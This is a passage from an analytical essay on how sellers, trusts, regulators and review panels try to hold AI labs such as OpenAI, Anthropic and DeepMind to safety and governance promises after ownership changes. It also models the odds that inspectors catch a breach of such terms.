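A foundation that holds the votes doesn't need a judge's permission to act for the company. OpenAI has had this structure since 28 October 2025. Its non-profit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. At the time of the change, the Foundation owned about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. But only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them, so its control doesn't depend on having the largest stake.

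The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases its models. It can require extra safeguards or stop a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board and attends the company's board meetings as an observer. Unlike observers in a typical investment contract, he leads a committee that can act on what he hears.

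Part of this arrangement consists of promises OpenAI made to public officials. OpenAI's non-profit held its assets for a charitable purpose, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have gone to court to oppose the restructuring. Both agreed not to in return for these promises. When deciding safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the usual rule for a public benefit corporation, which has directors balance the two. The Foundation must keep its power over the directors, and OpenAI must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

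The attorneys general easily pass the first test, since OpenAI can't dismiss them. They have public money and legal staff. But they are elected politicians with many other duties, and their expertise is in charity and consumer law. An attorney general could probably tell whether OpenAI had abolished the safety committee, but would find it much harder to judge whether the committee had approved a dangerous model.

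The Foundation's own interests are a more serious concern. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, the Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, which it plans to spend on causes such as curing diseases. If delaying a model cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the Foundation would lose $13 billion on paper. Its directors could honestly believe that the money would do more good than the delay. Nearly all of them also sat on the company's board when the structure began, so they would often be reviewing their own decisions. Delaware's attorney general partly addressed this overlap by requiring that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, not serve on the company's board.

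Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 brought more technical knowledge to OpenAI's oversight. He led the company's research on aligning language models until 2021 and later worked on AI safety for the US government. His expertise doesn't remove the Foundation's financial interest, however. Nor does legal control guarantee that directors can act, since in November 2023 OpenAI's directors had full legal control but couldn't use it when the staff and Microsoft opposed them.

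### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried to separate the power to choose directors from financial interest in the company. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in September 2023, holds a special class of shares that elects some of the company's directors. The number was to rise in stages until the Trust could elect a majority of the board. Anthropic selected the first five trustees, including Christiano. Trustees serve one-year terms, choose their own successors and own no Anthropic shares themselves.

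A trustee who votes to slow down a product therefore loses no money if the share price falls. The Trust can also replace a director without going to court, so it needs a legal budget less than Ben & Jerry's board does. But the Trust's influence is indirect. It can't order Anthropic to withhold a model, and the directors it elects still owe their duties to the company. Anthropic must notify the trustees of certain actions that could significantly change the business, but this doesn't give them the power to block those actions.

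Anthropic's announcement also describes a "failsafe" that lets a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority increases as the Trust gains power. Anthropic presented the failsafe as protection in case the untested design turned out badly. Critics replied that the Trust's independence depends on numbers that the announcement left out.

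New funding rounds can weaken this protection, as they can an investor's veto, by reducing the share of votes that founders and staff could use to block a change. A company that offers shares to the public in the United States must normally describe voting rights and arrangements that affect control, so its prospectus is the place to look for the actual threshold.

Anthropic's two largest corporate backers have unusually limited formal rights for the money they have provided. Court documents reported in March 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, could not own more than 15%, and had no votes, board seat or board observer. Amazon, which had by then committed $8 billion, also held a minority stake without a board seat. These limits make it harder for either company to use the failsafe, at least if only voting shares count. But both supply Anthropic with computing power, as Microsoft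 did for OpenAI.

A buyer of the whole company would normally acquire or cancel the Trust's shares at closing. For the Trust's power to survive a sale, the trustees have to keep those shares while the buyer takes everything else. At the news agency Reuters, a separate company holds a "founders share" with enough votes to defeat anyone who threatens Reuters' editorial independence, and this arrangement continued after the Canadian publisher Thomson bought Reuters in 2008. The sellers of an AI lab could copy it, but they would need a buyer willing to pay for a company it could not fully control.

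### Competition authorities and merger commitments

Large mergers often need approval from a competition authority, which can make approval depend on promises by the buyer. In the European Union, the companies usually propose these commitments after the European Commission has identified a problem. If the Commission accepts them, they become part of its decision. A monitoring trustee, usually an accounting or consulting firm, then checks whether the buyer complies. The buyer pays the trustee, but the Commission has to approve the choice, and the trustee reports to the Commission.

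Google accepted such commitments when it bought Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers. In December 2020 it promised that for ten years it would not use European users' health data from Fitbit devices for advertising, and would keep that data technically separate. The trustee could inspect Google's records and question its staff, and the Commission could extend the advertising promise for up to ten more years. If a buyer breaks its commitments, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover and, in serious cases, withdraw its approval of the merger. A safety condition with these features would be much stronger than DeepMind's ethics board was, from what is known about it.

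A company's statement offers less protection if the authority does not turn it into a commitment, as Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp shows. In 2014 Facebook told the European Commission that it could not reliably match WhatsApp users with their Facebook accounts automatically. Two years later WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities. The Commission found that automatic matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook's staff had known this. In May 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million for giving incorrect or misleading information.

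The fine was well under 1% of the announced $19 billion purchase price. The merger's approval stayed in force because the Commission had not based it solely on the misleading statement. The Commission fined Facebook for what it had told investigators, not for linking the accounts. If the buyer of an AI lab told an authority that the lab would keep its own safety team, the authority could punish the buyer for lying about its plans at the time. The authority could do much less if the buyer had been sincere and changed its mind a year later.

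The main difficulty is that competition authorities have no general power to make AI safe. The European Commission asks whether a merger would significantly impede effective competition, and any commitments it accepts have to address that problem. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority applies a similar test. Authorities can consider safety as an aspect of quality. If two labs competed to offer business customers the more reliable and secure model, a merger between them could remove that pressure, much as mergers can weaken competition over privacy. But this argument covers only the kinds of safety that customers compare when they choose a product. It doesn't easily apply to the risk that a model could help a stranger build a weapon, and it fails if the buyer and the lab don't compete.

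National security law probably offers a better route in the UK. Since January 2022, both British and foreign buyers have had to notify the government before taking more than 25% of a company that does certain kinds of AI work, and ministers can block the purchase or attach conditions to it. Google's purchase of DeepMind would very likely need approval today, and ministers could demand limits on military customers or strict protection for the lab's models. But ministers would choose those conditions and could later relax them without asking the sellers.

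## Monitoring a lab inside a larger company

The holder of a safety condition can enforce it only after learning that the buyer has broken it. A former investor has few ways to find out, since inspection rights and observer seats usually end at closing. The investor may still have friends at the lab, but they now work for the buyer and usually can't discuss unreleased systems with outsiders.

Suppose the buyer promised to run certain tests before every release. Outsiders can see the release but not whether the tests took place. The buyer may publish a summary of its testing, but it decides what the summary includes.

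Six obstacles can prevent the holder from checking a condition. Each has a sign that the holder may notice before any breach.

| Obstacle | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Lapsed information rights | The holder's most recent document about the lab dates from before the sale. |
| Confidentiality | The owner won't name the reviewers or say whether they have met. |
| A review body the owner can close | The owner's managers approve its members and pay its costs. |
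| Overseers with rival interests | A reviewer funds, advises or plans a competing lab. |
| Staff and code mixed with the owner's | The owner can't list the systems that the condition covers. |
| Terms too vague to check | People who agree on the facts disagree about whether the owner kept its promise. |

These signs mean that the holder would probably miss a breach if one happened. They don't prove a breach, since an honest owner may also want secrecy or reorganise its research. Most of them appeared during DeepMind's years inside Google.

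### The ethics board's meeting at SpaceX

DeepMind's ethics board first met on 14 August 2015, more than 18 months after the sale, and no later meeting is on public record. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, cite three people familiar with the meeting who said it took place in a conference room outside Elon Musk's office at SpaceX.

The founders had asked for an independent board of technologists and ethicists, according to Metz and colleagues. Musk was a strange choice for such a board because he had tried to buy DeepMind himself and had argued with Larry Page over AI, possibly only weeks before the board met. Metz and colleagues date the argument to Musk's birthday party in July 2015, two years later than Musk's biographer does.

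Musk was also discussing a competitor to Google. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to him that if someone was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. A few weeks after the party, Musk had the dinner with Altman and several researchers that led to OpenAI. By 20 November, Altman was planning to make Musk one of the new lab's first three directors, according to an email OpenAI later published. OpenAI was announced in December, four months after the SpaceX meeting.

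There is no public evidence that Musk used anything he heard at the meeting. But DeepMind had an obvious reason to tell him less once he was helping to start a rival. A reviewer can do little to oversee a lab that won't share its plans.

In his November email, Altman also proposed that OpenAI's bylaws require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety, and that researchers' employment contracts refer to the rule. Researchers could then help monitor compliance, because they would be able to recognise a breach and usually hear about a release before outsiders do. The email records only a plan, but a lab's sellers could ask a buyer for the same terms.

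Critics of DeepMind's arrangement can point out that the promise of a board helped Google win the sale, but the board has only one known meeting. Mallaby reports a view more favourable to the company, that the outsiders had distorted incentives. Musk's case supports that view. This is a good reason to choose different outsiders but a weak reason to have none, because Google's managers have an even larger stake in DeepMind's products. By 2021, Google executives reportedly led the ethics board that reviewed DeepMind's work.

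A sale agreement could bar anyone who funds, owns or works for a competing lab from serving as a reviewer, and require reviewers to resign before they start discussing a new one. Qualified reviewers would then be hard to find, because the people who understand advanced AI best often work for a competitor or invest in one.

DeepMind seemed to recognise this problem. In January 2017 a spokesperson told The Guardian that the company needed independent experts from outside AI who had dealt with ethical questions in other fields, and that teaching them the subject would take a lot of time. A year earlier, Hassabis had said that the board's main purpose so far was to educate its members, and that nothing major enough to announce had happened. Reviewers from other fields are less likely to have a competing interest, but they depend on the lab to explain what they are reviewing.

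Three years after the sale, Google and DeepMind still refused to say who belonged to the ethics board, what it discussed or whether it had officially met, though the Guardian had asked repeatedly. Another AI company, Lucid.AI, had named all six members of its ethics board. Nick Bostrom defended DeepMind's silence, saying the board dealt with long-term issues, so it mattered more to do the job well than quickly.

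Bostrom's argument could explain why the board had not published any decisions, but not why its members had to be anonymous. A list of names and meeting dates would reveal very little about DeepMind's research, and without one, outsiders could not tell whether the board was being discreet or had stopped meeting.

### DeepMind Health's Independent Review Panel

DeepMind was much more open about its medical work. In February 2016 it set up DeepMind Health, whose main product was Streams, an app that warned doctors and nurses when a hospital patient showed signs of acute kidney injury. Streams used patient records from the National Health Service (NHS), Britain's public health system. DeepMind expected people to worry about a Google company having these records, so it invited nine public figures to review the unit. Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired the group, which included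 Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal The Lancet.

The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) wrote in its second annual report that its reviewers did not have to sign non-disclosure agreements and could order outside studies at DeepMind's expense. DeepMind asked only that they publish a report every year. According to Huppert's *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, DeepMind had no say over the contents, and the reviewers could see anything they wanted except confidential patient data.

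They used this freedom in their first year to hire a security firm, which examined everything from the app's code to the physical protection of the data centre. They published the firm's findings in full, including a few minor weaknesses. When Huppert asked Microsoft's health business whether it would allow a similar inspection, it replied that it had no need to because it knew its software was secure.

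The reviewers also hired a lawyer to examine DeepMind's agreement with the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals that had given DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients. Some critics said DeepMind had more control over the records than the law allowed. The lawyer concluded that DeepMind had only processed the records on the hospitals' behalf. The Information Commissioner, Britain's privacy regulator, reached the same view of DeepMind's role in July 2017, but found that the Royal Free had broken data protection law by providing the records for testing. Huppert says the panel would have published the lawyer's advice whatever the conclusion.

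In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah, who then ran the Royal Statistical Society, praised the panel's access, budget and freedom to speak. He urged other companies with sensitive data to set up similar panels. But Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* reported in 2017 that the reviewers seemed unsure how DeepMind applied AI to medical records. Part of the confusion may have come from Streams, which displayed alerts from a standard NHS formula and did not use AI.

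The reviewers' freedom to publish also limited what they could learn. DeepMind Health could share its own affairs with them, but Huppert explains that they could not hear about Alphabet's plans because those discussions required a non-disclosure agreement. The panel therefore knew a great deal about the unit but much less about Alphabet, which could overrule it.

A safety reviewer in an AI lab would face the same choice, probably in a more severe form, because most of what matters is secret. As a compromise, reviewers could keep technical and commercial details confidential but be free to say publicly whether the owner has kept its promise. They also need the right to give the full evidence to whoever can sue.

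### What the panel warned about in 2018

In June 2018 the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel asked how well the unit could resist if Alphabet told it to do something it had promised not to do, and what would happen if a new chief executive disagreed with the old promises. The law would still apply, but many of DeepMind Health's promises went beyond it. The panel recommended that the company look for ways to make such promises hold after a change of leadership or a decision by its owner.

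The panel also found a promise that was hard to check. DeepMind Health's website stated that patient data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", but a project to detect breast cancer was going to store scans, with patients' identities removed, on Google's cloud service. The reviewers accepted that Google's cloud was very secure but noted that some people might think the company was already breaking its promise.

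The reviewers knew where the scans would be stored but could not say whether DeepMind was keeping its promise, because "connected" had no agreed meaning. The word could mean that data was stored on Google's computers, seen by Google's staff or used in Google's advertising. It would have been much easier to check a promise that no Google employee outside DeepMind Health would open a patient's record, because computer systems can log who opens a file.

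The panel's position was weaker than its access suggested. Its members, who had worked unpaid, proposed that DeepMind pay each of them £6,157 a year. The panel's chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new members, but DeepMind's head of applied AI would have the final say. DeepMind also asked for at least five working days' notice before the panel published anything outside the annual report. The panel agreed to all of this. Each term is fairly ordinary, but together they gave DeepMind control over the membership and funding of the panel that was monitoring it.

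DeepMind welcomed the report. King (2018), in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, wrote that the reviewers' "robust challenges make us better".

### How the panel ended

Five months later, on 13 November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google. In *Scaling Streams with Google*, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) presented the move as a way to bring the app to doctors and nurses around the world. They promised that hospitals would keep control of patient data but did not mention the panel. Research Professional News reported that the move would end the panel's work.

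A DeepMind spokesperson told Hern (2018), in *Google 'betrays patient trust' with DeepMind Health move*, that the panel had been designed for "a UK entity" and probably would not suit a global project. This was a reasonable argument for changing the panel, since reviewers chosen for their knowledge of British healthcare might well have struggled to assess hospitals in India or the United States. But Google could have added reviewers from other countries, or kept the panel for the British hospitals still using Streams.

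The privacy researcher Julia Powles called the transfer "an atrocious breach of trust". Mustafa Suleyman had written in July 2016 that nobody would ever link patient data with Google's accounts, products or services, but Streams was now a Google product. In a press report reproduced in BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data also halts independent*, Powles said DeepMind's promise had always been "meaningless without a contractual back-up".

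DeepMind replied that the hospitals still controlled patient data and that its contracts with them still applied. Huppert said he was confident that Google would handle the data properly. The contracts did give patients considerable protection, and the move to Google did not remove it. But Powles has the stronger case on the public promise, because ordinary readers of Suleyman's statement would not have expected Streams to become a Google product.

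The transfer became official in September 2019 (DeepMind, 2019). Huppert writes that the panel lasted two and a half years, so it had probably stopped work well before the handover was complete. Questions about Google's access to the data were most pressing during the handover. The research side of DeepMind Health went back to DeepMind and the app went to Google Health, and Huppert writes that neither adopted a similar form of review.

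The panel improved DeepMind Health in several ways, particularly its work with patients, but it could not protect itself from a reorganisation. The sellers of an AI lab can guard against this by giving reviewers the right to keep inspecting a covered project if the buyer moves it to another team, and by requiring the buyer to get the reviewers' consent before ending the review.

Google's next attempt at outside advice ended even sooner. On 26 March 2019 it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, an eight-person group to advise it on AI ethics. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google cancelled the council on 4 April, before it met.

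The council was unrelated to the terms of DeepMind's sale, and no contract obliged Google to keep it. Its history gives an owner one legitimate reason for secrecy, since the argument would not have started if Google had not disclosed the members' names. But that disclosure is also what allowed critics to object to James, whereas the public could not raise a similar objection to Musk's place in DeepMind's review because it did not know about it.

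### Finding DeepMind's technology inside Google

Outsiders could at least follow Streams when it moved, because it was a separate app with its own name. Most of DeepMind's work was harder to follow. By 2018 Google was using it to cool data centres, extend the battery life of Android phones and turn text into speech, according to Hassabis and colleagues. Hodson reports that DeepMind billed other Alphabet companies £54 million in 2017. An inspector could have used those bills to trace where the technology went.

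Tracing it became much harder in April 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain into Google DeepMind, under Hassabis. The new group built Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. Researchers at Google, several of them in Brain, had invented the transformer, the design behind almost all large language models. DeepMind had long experience with reinforcement learning. People from both groups worked on Gemini, using Google's chips and data.

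Suppose the terms of DeepMind's sale ban any military use of "DeepMind technology", and Google sells an army a service built on Gemini. If an inspector goes by which company owns the model, Google could avoid the ban by registering Gemini to a different part of the group. If the inspector goes by whether DeepMind's staff built it, the ban would cover nearly everything, because most of the people who build Google's leading models have worked for Google DeepMind since the merger. Google could fairly object that it never agreed to such a broad ban in 2014.

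Looking for DeepMind's code would not be enough to determine which of Google's AI systems the ban covers either. Engineers can reimplement a method without copying any code, and anyone can use the many methods DeepMind published in scientific papers. Depending on the test, the ban could therefore cover almost none of Google's AI or almost all of it.

The parties can reduce this problem if they deal with it before the teams merge. At closing, they could list the lab's models, code and main research projects. The buyer would then add each new system that uses anything on the list, while its engineers still remember what they used. The agreement could also state that if the buyer combines the lab with another team, the condition covers everything the combined team produces. A buyer may refuse this, but the sellers would then know that their condition might not hold after the teams merge.

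A merger also weakens the most useful source of information, the staff. Researchers who joined DeepMind after 2014 or came from Brain had no particular reason to know the confidential terms of the sale, so they could have worked on a forbidden project without realising it was forbidden.

### The odds of catching a breach

Even a complete list of projects may be too long for an inspector to check in full. Suppose the owner has 200 projects, two of them break the terms, and an inspector examines 20 chosen at random. The inspector has a 180 in 200 chance of missing the first of the two and, having missed it, a 179 in 199 chance of also missing the second. The chance of missing both is therefore about 81%, which leaves about a 19% chance of finding at least one.

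Suppose that half of such findings lead to a penalty of $200 million, because some disputes fail in court or end in a settlement without payment. The owner's expected cost is then 19% × 50% × $200 million, or about $19 million. If breaking the terms is worth $50 million to the owner, doing so is profitable on average unless the penalty exceeds about $525 million.

A court might refuse to enforce such a large sum, so the sellers may do better by improving the inspection. The table keeps the $200 million penalty and changes only how the inspector works.

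| Inspection | Chance of finding a breach | Owner's expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 projects at random, once | 19% | $19 million |
| 59 projects at random, once | 50% | $50 million |
| 20 projects at random every year for five years | 65% | $65 million |
| 20 projects at random from the 40 riskiest, once | 76% | $76 million |

The last row assumes that both forbidden projects are among the 40 riskiest. An inspector who knows where to look can then deter the breach without examining any more projects, so it helps to have reviewers who understand the technology and staff willing to talk to them. The five-year figure assumes that both breaches continue throughout and that the owner pays only once.

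These calculations assume that the inspector always recognises a breach, that the penalty is the same for one forbidden project or two, and that the owner cares only about its average financial result. A real owner would also have to consider legal fees, bad publicity and the possible loss of researchers, which make a breach less attractive. But the calculations also assume that the owner lists every project honestly. If it leaves the two forbidden projects off the list, the inspector will never find them by sampling, so the size of the penalty makes no difference.

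An agreement should therefore treat an incomplete list as a breach in itself. It should also let employees report a missing project directly to the inspector and forbid the owner from punishing them for it. A few well-placed employees may help the inspector more than a much larger sample would.

### Outside checks announced in 2026

AI companies and governments have recently proposed stronger outside checks. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a lab and assess its systems. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported that month.

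Someone who works in the lab every week could learn much more than a panel that meets four times a year, and might notice a project that is missing from a list. But evaluators who rely on the company for access may hesitate to criticise it, and a company can withdraw a voluntary pledge. Neither pledge binds Google. Embedded evaluators also have a different job from someone who monitors a sale agreement. They might correctly conclude that a model is safe to release while the company sells it to an army in breach of a ban on military use.

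Google signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, along with Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor of internal controls would normally check whether the company follows its own procedures, so it would have no reason to examine a promise to a lab's former owners, or Nvidia's promises about Hugging Face, unless the company had made them part of those procedures.

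Illinois will require outside audits starting in 2028, and this legal duty should be harder to abandon than a voluntary pledge. But an audit required by law usually covers only the duties in that law and any safety plan the law requires. A private promise about surveillance or the lab's independence would probably fall outside the audit, and the former owners might never see the full results.

None of these checks would automatically cover a private sale condition, but sellers can use them. They could require the buyer to include the condition in its published safety plan, which would give a statutory auditor a reason to look at it. They could also require the buyer to have its auditor answer a few specific questions every year, an arrangement accountants call agreed-upon procedures. The auditor might check whether the register of covered systems is complete, whether the review body approved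 each release and whether any military customer has access. It would send the answers directly to the holder of the condition.

A buyer is more likely to accept this than a new inspector, because the auditor already has access and already keeps the company's secrets. The holder should also have to approve any change of auditor. Otherwise the buyer could replace an auditor who reported a breach.

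## Reopening the terms once the lab is owned

Founders who find that their original safety terms don't work can ask the owner for better ones, but the owner has much less reason to agree than it had as a bidder. DeepMind's founders negotiated with Google for legal independence from 2015 to 2021 and ended up with an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives.

Neither company has published the terms they discussed. The Wall Street Journal report that revealed the end of the talks relied on unnamed people familiar with them, and Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) reproduces part of it. Details of the earlier offers come from later accounts, so the sums and dates are less certain than they would be in a signed contract.

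### From a nine-member board to the end of the talks

The talks began in 2015, the year DeepMind's ethics board held its only known meeting, at SpaceX. Google was also reorganising that year under a new parent company, Alphabet, and turning some units far from the search business into separate companies. This probably made a separate DeepMind easier to imagine.

One proposal would have given DeepMind a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. A majority required five votes, so either company's members would have needed at least two independents to outvote the other's. Much would have depended on who chose the independents. If Alphabet chose them, it could have built a bloc of six. If each company could veto the other's candidates, the seats might have stayed empty, and a three-three tie would have left Google's existing control in place.

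As the only shareholder, Google could also have dismissed the independent directors soon after they blocked something. Section 168 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 allows this even if the company has promised the director otherwise. The founders could have protected the board by holding shares with extra votes on removing a director, a device the House of Lords accepted in *Bushell v Faith* (1970).

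By 2016 the talks had produced a term sheet, a short outline of a deal that lawyers later turn into a full contract. Most of a term sheet is usually not binding, so either side could still change its mind. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive since 2015, objected that AI was central to Google.

Pichai's objection was about who controlled the technology, so a better safety plan could not answer it. Google could tolerate an unusual structure more easily for a research lab with distant goals than for the source of its future products. DeepMind's success made the problem worse. In 2016 its program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go in a match that 280 million people watched, according to Hodson. The victory helped the founders' reputation, but Google also saw from it how much it would be giving up.

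The founders then planned to raise $5 billion from outside investors, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the professional network LinkedIn, pledged $1 billion of that. The money could have funded an independent DeepMind, but only if Google agreed to release it. It could also have funded a new lab if the founders left, though they would have had to start without DeepMind's code, patents and computers.

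Another idea was to turn DeepMind into a company limited by guarantee, a legal form that many British charities use. Such a company has members instead of shareholders, so there are no shares for a buyer to acquire. Each member promises to pay a small sum, often £1, if the company fails. The report that Slashdot reproduces says the founders argued that such powerful AI "shouldn't be controlled by a single corporate entity". Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, also lists a partial spin-out among the options, which would presumably have left Google with a stake.

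A company limited by guarantee is independent only if its members are, because the members can appoint and remove its directors. If Google had been the sole member, little would have changed. UK law also has no direct way to convert a company with shares into this form, so DeepMind would probably have needed a new company, and Google would have had to transfer the lab's staff, code and patents to it. Google might still have earned a return by licensing DeepMind's inventions, but it would have given up an asset it could control or sell. Google reportedly told the founders that the idea made no sense after all the money it had put into the lab.

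A second term sheet, in 2018, provided for $15 billion over ten years. That would have averaged $1.5 billion a year, about four times DeepMind's 2017 loss, which Hodson puts at £282 million (roughly $360 million at the time). The table uses that loss to show how long each sum would have lasted.

| Yearly growth in DeepMind's losses | $5 billion lasts | $15 billion lasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 years | 42 years |
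| 25% | 7 years | 11 years |
| 50% | 5 years | 7½ years |

Even the smaller sum could have supported a lab of DeepMind's 2017 size for a long time, but the founders wanted to build AGI and expected to need far more computing power. If losses grew by 50% a year, they would pass $1.5 billion in the fifth year. DeepMind would then have had to ask for more money, and Google could have asked for more control in return. Yearly instalments would also have let Google threaten to stop paying, so the founders would have needed an enforceable contract or much of the money in advance.

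The 2018 terms never became a final agreement. Larry Page, whom Hodson describes as DeepMind's sympathiser at the top of the company, stepped down as chief executive of the parent company, Alphabet, in December 2019. Pichai, who had objected to the founders' plan, took over that job as well. Suleyman, the founder who had pushed hardest for outside oversight, moved from DeepMind to Google at about the same time. Both changes probably weakened DeepMind's position, though neither explains why Google waited until 2021 to end the talks.

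On a video call in late April 2021, Hassabis told DeepMind's staff that the effort to gain more autonomy was over. He also said that an ethics board staffed mostly by senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and how Google applied it. These executives know which products are coming and can stop one, but they answer to Google's chief executive, so they are badly placed to resist him. The nine-member plan would have given Alphabet only a third of the seats.

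It is unclear how the 2021 board related to the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which reportedly gave another board control over any AGI DeepMind built. If that agreement was as solid as Hodson's source believed, the founders already had the protection that mattered most to them. Six years of talks suggest they didn't think the agreement was enough. They may also have wanted control over systems short of AGI, since the agreement apparently left those to Google.

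### What the founders could threaten

Google had the stronger position because it already owned what the founders wanted to take with them. An employer normally owns the inventions and code its staff produce at work, and Google owned DeepMind, the founders' employer. The sale reportedly limited Google's control of DeepMind's intellectual property, but that limit would not have entitled the founders to leave with that property.

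DeepMind's founders had also accepted terms that restricted them from working for a rival (non-compete) and from recruiting former colleagues (non-solicitation). English courts enforce such terms only if they are no broader than reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate business interest. Courts are more willing to enforce them against someone who received a large sum for selling a business, as the founders had. The founders might therefore have had to wait before opening a competing lab, and researchers who wanted to join them might have found other jobs in the meantime.

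They still had influence because few people could do DeepMind's work, and many of those people were loyal to Hassabis. Hodson thought Google would rather employ them at arm's length than lose them to Facebook or Apple. DeepMind's public successes also helped because they would have made a mass departure embarrassing for Google, although Hodson notes that the lab had to keep producing new ones.

The founders could win some concessions by threatening to leave, but not independence. Suppose Google's managers expect the company to lose $8 billion if the founders leave with many of their researchers, and think there is a 25% chance of this if they refuse a request. Refusing then costs Google $2 billion on average. The managers should agree to a request that costs less than that, such as a bigger research budget or a promise to keep the lab in London. If independence would cost Google $10 billion,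 they should refuse it even if they are certain the founders will go.

This fits what happened reasonably well. Although DeepMind lost hundreds of millions of pounds, Hodson wrote in 2019 that Google had not interfered much. The founders seem to have had enough influence to protect their daily freedom but not enough to get a legal right to it. As AI became more valuable to Google, what the company stood to lose by granting independence probably grew faster than what it stood to lose if the founders left.

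Employees can also lose influence by leaving one at a time. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Hassabis, and at least two other senior London researchers recently left for Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). Each departure hurt Google, but none came with a demand that Google could meet. In May 2026 a group of London staff began campaigning for a union, which would let them bargain together. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service. Compulsory union recognition in the UK normally covers pay, hours and holidays, so even a successful campaign might not give staff a say over how Google uses their models.

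Computing power is another reason for a lab to stay with its owner. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* relays a CNBC report that Google divides its chips among researchers, products and cloud customers years in advance, but can change its priorities at short notice. An independent DeepMind would have become a cloud customer. Unless DeepMind had a long contract guaranteeing its supply, Google could have slowed its research without breaking any promise about governance.

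DeepMind's former investors, including Founders Fund, Tallinn and Musk, had no formal part in the talks because they had sold their shares in 2014. If Google and DeepMind were the only signatories to the safety agreement, they could have weakened or cancelled it without asking anyone else. Hoffman's offer of new money was probably more useful to the founders than anything the original backers could still do. An investor who wants a say in later changes needs a sale agreement that gives them the right to be notified of any amendment and to refuse it.

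Founders can also use the sale agreement to strengthen their position in later talks. Suppose a founder is owed £20 million from the sale over the next two years, would forfeit it by resigning, and could not join a competitor for a year after leaving. The agreement could provide that a serious breach of the safety terms makes the money payable at once and ends the non-compete and non-solicitation terms. A threat to resign in protest would then be much more credible. A neutral arbitrator would have to decide whether a breach had happened, because founders who just wanted to leave would have a reason to allege one.

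### Hassabis's case for influence from within

Hassabis came to think that personal trust was more useful than a governance structure. He told his biographer that he had first "wanted to ensure safety in a way that would be trustless", according to *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* by Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher who worked at Google DeepMind until June 2026. Hassabis apparently meant a structure that would work whoever was in charge. He later worked to build trust with Google's leaders instead, so that he would have a seat "at the table" and could help decide safety questions when they came up.

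This view has considerable merit. A contract covers what its drafters foresaw, and a lawsuit over it may take years, whereas a trusted executive can object on the day a problem appears. The executive also hears about plans that an outside board might never discover. Formal power can also fail, as OpenAI's directors found when they dismissed Sam Altman. But Hassabis had spent six years asking for a structure without getting one, so his preference for trust may partly be a way of accepting the only option Google left him.

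DeepMind was also reluctant to give its own overseers formal power. Mike Bracken, a member of the panel that reviewed DeepMind Health, resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was more for show than real oversight, according to several people who spoke to Hodson. He had asked Suleyman to give the reviewers powers like those of non-executive directors, and Suleyman reportedly scoffed. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this, and the panel's chair argued that the panel's freedom to speak publicly was more radical than such powers. DeepMind's leaders were seeking independence from Google during the same period, so they evidently saw the value of formal power when they lacked it themselves.

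Hassabis doesn't think trust is enough for the whole industry. In July 2026 he called for a US watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate a slowdown if the dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* compares the proposal to FINRA, the body that polices American stockbrokers. This is consistent with his view of DeepMind's own governance, because a strict structure at one lab restrains only that lab, while a regulator can restrain all of them at once.

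Turner replies that Hassabis's seat should have produced visible results. Turner wrote a 25-page proposal with suggested contract wording and methods of oversight before Google signed the Pentagon contract that led him to resign. He sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Relatively junior employees reviewed it first, and the senior staff never replied. Turner argues that Hassabis was present for every such decision, yet the final contract contained no binding concession to employees with ethical concerns.

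Hassabis may have prevented something worse, since outsiders rarely hear about a bad idea that an executive quietly stopped. Turner accepts that this is possible, but he considers the terms Google agreed to close to the worst he had imagined, which leaves little room for Hassabis to have prevented worse ones. Turner's argument is strong for that contract but weaker as a judgement on Hassabis's whole career at Google, where many decisions never became public. He is also not neutral, since he gave up his job over the question.

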